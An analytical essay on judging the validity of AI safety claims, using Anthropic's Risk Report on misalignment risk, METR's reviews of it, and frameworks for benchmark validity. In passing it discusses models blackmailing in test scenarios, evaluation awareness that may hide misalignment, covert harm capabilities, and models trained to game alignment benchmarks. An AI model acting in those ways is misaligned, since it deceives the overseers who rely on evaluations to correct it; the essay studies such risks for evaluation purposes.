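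Predictive validity transfers only when someone has outcome data. Nobody yet knows whether a new benchmark will predict outcomes, and past results give little reason to assume that it will. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts and Apollo Research's precursor tests were both poor predictors. Simulated deployment did better, but it samples fresh conversations for each forecast, so its success is not evidence that fixed benchmarks predict well.

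### Checks of content and construction

The four criterion characteristic subtypes transfer as checks on the benchmark, though they are much better at showing that a test is bad than that it is good. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities relevant to the European Union's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A model could therefore get a perfect score on all those benchmarks without providing evidence about loss of control.

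Model and theory validity are the most useful of the four for safety claims because they can reveal what a test leaves out. But they depend on an accurate account of how harm happens, and Hong and colleagues found that experts had misjudged which laboratory steps would stop a novice. Instance validity is weaker, since a new test can match an established one and share its gaps. Method validity mainly helps with faults in how people build and run a test, such as letting developers submit a model many times and publish the best score.

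### Causes and settings

Causal efficacy transfers only where someone can alter the part of the system said to cause the result. For safety training, that person is usually the developer. Kutasov and colleagues could show which training data reduced blackmail in Anthropic's scenarios because they could train new versions of the models. An outside researcher can do the same with an open model, and a customer can rerun a benchmark with and without their own system prompt or filter. But a customer who uses a closed model through an interface cannot tell from the model's benchmark score whether training produced the refusals.

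Causal characteristic validity is of little use for benchmark-based safety claims. A benchmark score summarises a model's outputs, so comparing the scores of two versions tests causal efficacy. The characteristic subtype would apply if experts judged, for instance, whether safety training had made refusals more considerate, but a fixed scoring rule would rarely capture their judgement.

A fixed benchmark rarely has ecological validity for a general-purpose model because the model's users, tools and system prompts keep changing. The exception is a narrow product, such as a hospital chatbot tested on that hospital's patients' questions inside its own portal, but this evidence weakens once the questions change.

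External validity covers only the settings tested, and extending a claim to a new setting, such as another country, takes an argument that it is similar in the ways that matter. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study of retail tasks that compared simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Success rates were also consistently lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The study tested ability, but a safety score obtained with one kind of simulated user could change just as much with another.

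### Anthropic's claim about catastrophic risk

A real safety claim may rest on many kinds of evidence besides benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had rated the risk "very low" in February and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

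Anthropic makes its case in eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, skill at causing harm unnoticed). Three others are that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that severe misalignment appearing only in some contexts would also cause little expected harm. The remaining claims concern safeguards, the quality of the company's threat models, and the chance that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model.

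METR, which evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported the findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

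The checklist helps locate the disagreement about what the evidence measures. Anthropic's third claim relies partly on an alignment assessment, and the company acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement with that report was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

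This is a serious weakness. Suppose a company's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A "low" rating would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. If the methods produced a "low" rating only 5% of the time when the risk was high, the factor would be 19.

The predictive question has no direct answer, because a few months without a catastrophe are likely even if the risk is well above "low". Smaller incidents provide more information, and Anthropic raised its rating after some of them.

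The causal question matters most for predicting whether the rating will hold for later models. If limited capabilities kept the risk low, the rating could stop being true when a more capable model arrives, but if alignment training did, the rating might last longer, provided the training still works on the new model. Anthropic's first claim is already about capabilities, and METR gave it more weight than it gave the claims about alignment and safeguards.

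METR's explanation is a judgement, since neither organisation can run a simple ablation on the limits of a model's ability. The nearest experiment would put a more capable model behind the same safeguards, which is roughly what happens when a developer deploys a successor. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The August report covers that model, but its conclusion does not automatically extend to the next one.

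For context validity, the most relevant setting is inside Anthropic, because the company considers a catastrophe more likely to come from its internal use than from customers' use. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have overrated ecological validity. The rating is also weak evidence about other companies that might run equally capable models with different monitoring.

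Anthropic's claim that its threat models are sufficient concerns model validity. Outside experts could test the claim by looking for routes to catastrophe the company missed. Finding one would refute the claim. If they found none, how much that supported the claim would depend on how thoroughly they had searched.

### When a conclusion is better than its evidence

In the framework, a claim can be true and still have low validity. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and development, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

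The report cited a survey about model use, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

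A reader who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous may not care about this distinction. It matters to a regulator who expects the same kind of survey in the next report, because the method could produce a reassuring result about a dangerous model. The checklist should therefore record the quality of the evidence separately from the reviewer's opinion of the conclusion.

### Two other frameworks

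*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al.) starts with the claim and examines how far it goes beyond what was measured. This is a quick way to catch overstatements, such as concluding that a model reasons like an expert mathematician because it solves Olympiad problems. For Anthropic's report, the question would be whether tests and monitoring of particular models can support a conclusion about catastrophes that nobody has observed. The approach takes its kinds of validity from psychometrics, so it is less helpful for deciding whether capabilities, training or safeguards kept the risk low.

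Wallach and colleagues start with the concept being measured and distinguish four levels: everything people might mean by a term, an explicit definition, the instruments for measuring it, and the resulting measurements. This separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. Anthropic's distinction between misalignment throughout a model's behaviour and misalignment in particular contexts is part of the definition. A critic could reject that distinction without knowing how the company's alignment assessment works, or accept it and argue that the assessment would miss both kinds of misalignment.

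Wallach and colleagues offer seven "lenses" for examining validity, including content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. They say that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Another of their lenses, consequential validity, covers the way using a test can change what it measures, which none of Larsen and colleagues' types covers. For example, once developers train models to score well on an alignment benchmark, the score may become a worse sign of alignment.

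Larsen and colleagues emphasise two requirements that the other approaches do not. First, a claim needs a reference entity, so a reader of Anthropic's report has to ask what "low" is being compared with. It could be the company's February rating or a rival's models. Second, they treat the cause of a result as a separate claim that needs its own comparison. Their framework is most useful when a safety claim includes a causal explanation.

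Someone designing a new benchmark would do best to begin with Wallach and colleagues, since a better comparison cannot fix a vague definition. The approach of Salaudeen and colleagues is probably the fastest way to find the weakest step in a developer's finished announcement. The checklist combines parts of all three but has no question about consequences. A cautious user could add one, asking whether anyone has trained the model on this test or on something close to it.

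### Box-ticking

Critics could object that a checklist encourages people to satisfy the list instead of thinking about the claim. Something similar has happened with kappa, a measure of agreement. Many researchers cite a scale that calls a kappa above 0.61 "substantial". *Measurement Without Validity* points out that researchers use this scale to approve automated judges, although it was meant for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. The paper's own thresholds could become pass marks in the same way.

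Adding up ticks would also hide how faults combine. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a rough model for tests of agents:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

The three factors stand for the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Averaging the three would give 75%. The paper calls the model a heuristic, and the grading factor could not be estimated for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. The 42% is therefore only an illustration, but the reasoning is sound because good tasks cannot make up for incorrect grading.

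The best reply is to let the answers change the wording of the claim. A developer then gains nothing from ticking a box, because it has to show the evidence or make a smaller claim. The fictional developer, for example, announced that its model would rarely comply with harmful requests in use, because of its safety training, for all customers. Without an ablation, it should delete the reference to safety training. If it has tested only English messages in its default chat product, it should also delete "for all customers". Without outcome data, it can say only that the model refused 980 of 1,000 test requests, or that it refused more of them than its predecessor did.

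This does not remove the problem completely. A company can still choose a weak rival for its comparison or a setting where its model does well. A form cannot detect that, so someone who knows the subject has to read the answers.

### Missing data

A harder objection is that outsiders cannot answer most of the questions. They seldom have deployment records, and they cannot retrain a closed model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She worries that it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims.

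If the items are public, outsiders can still do useful work. They can compare models on the items, look for missing harms, check the grader against human judgement and score an agent that does nothing. For the rest, they can use the checklist to decide which data to request. A regulator who asks for "more transparency" may just get a longer document. A request for specific figures, such as the model's failure rates with and without its filter, is harder to evade because the developer has to either provide them or refuse.

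A blank answer may mean that the company has no evidence or that it keeps its evidence private. Private evidence could either support or weaken a safety claim. In October, such evidence made Anthropic's monitoring look worse.

Reviewers with access to private evidence can reduce this ambiguity. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic provided extensive additional non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so the difference in access may not explain why their findings differed.

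The terms of access also affect how much outsiders can learn from a published review. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but did not use it, and it made no redactions. Still, when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked other, more critical reviews. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. A reviewer could similarly mark which checklist answers rest on evidence that the public cannot see.
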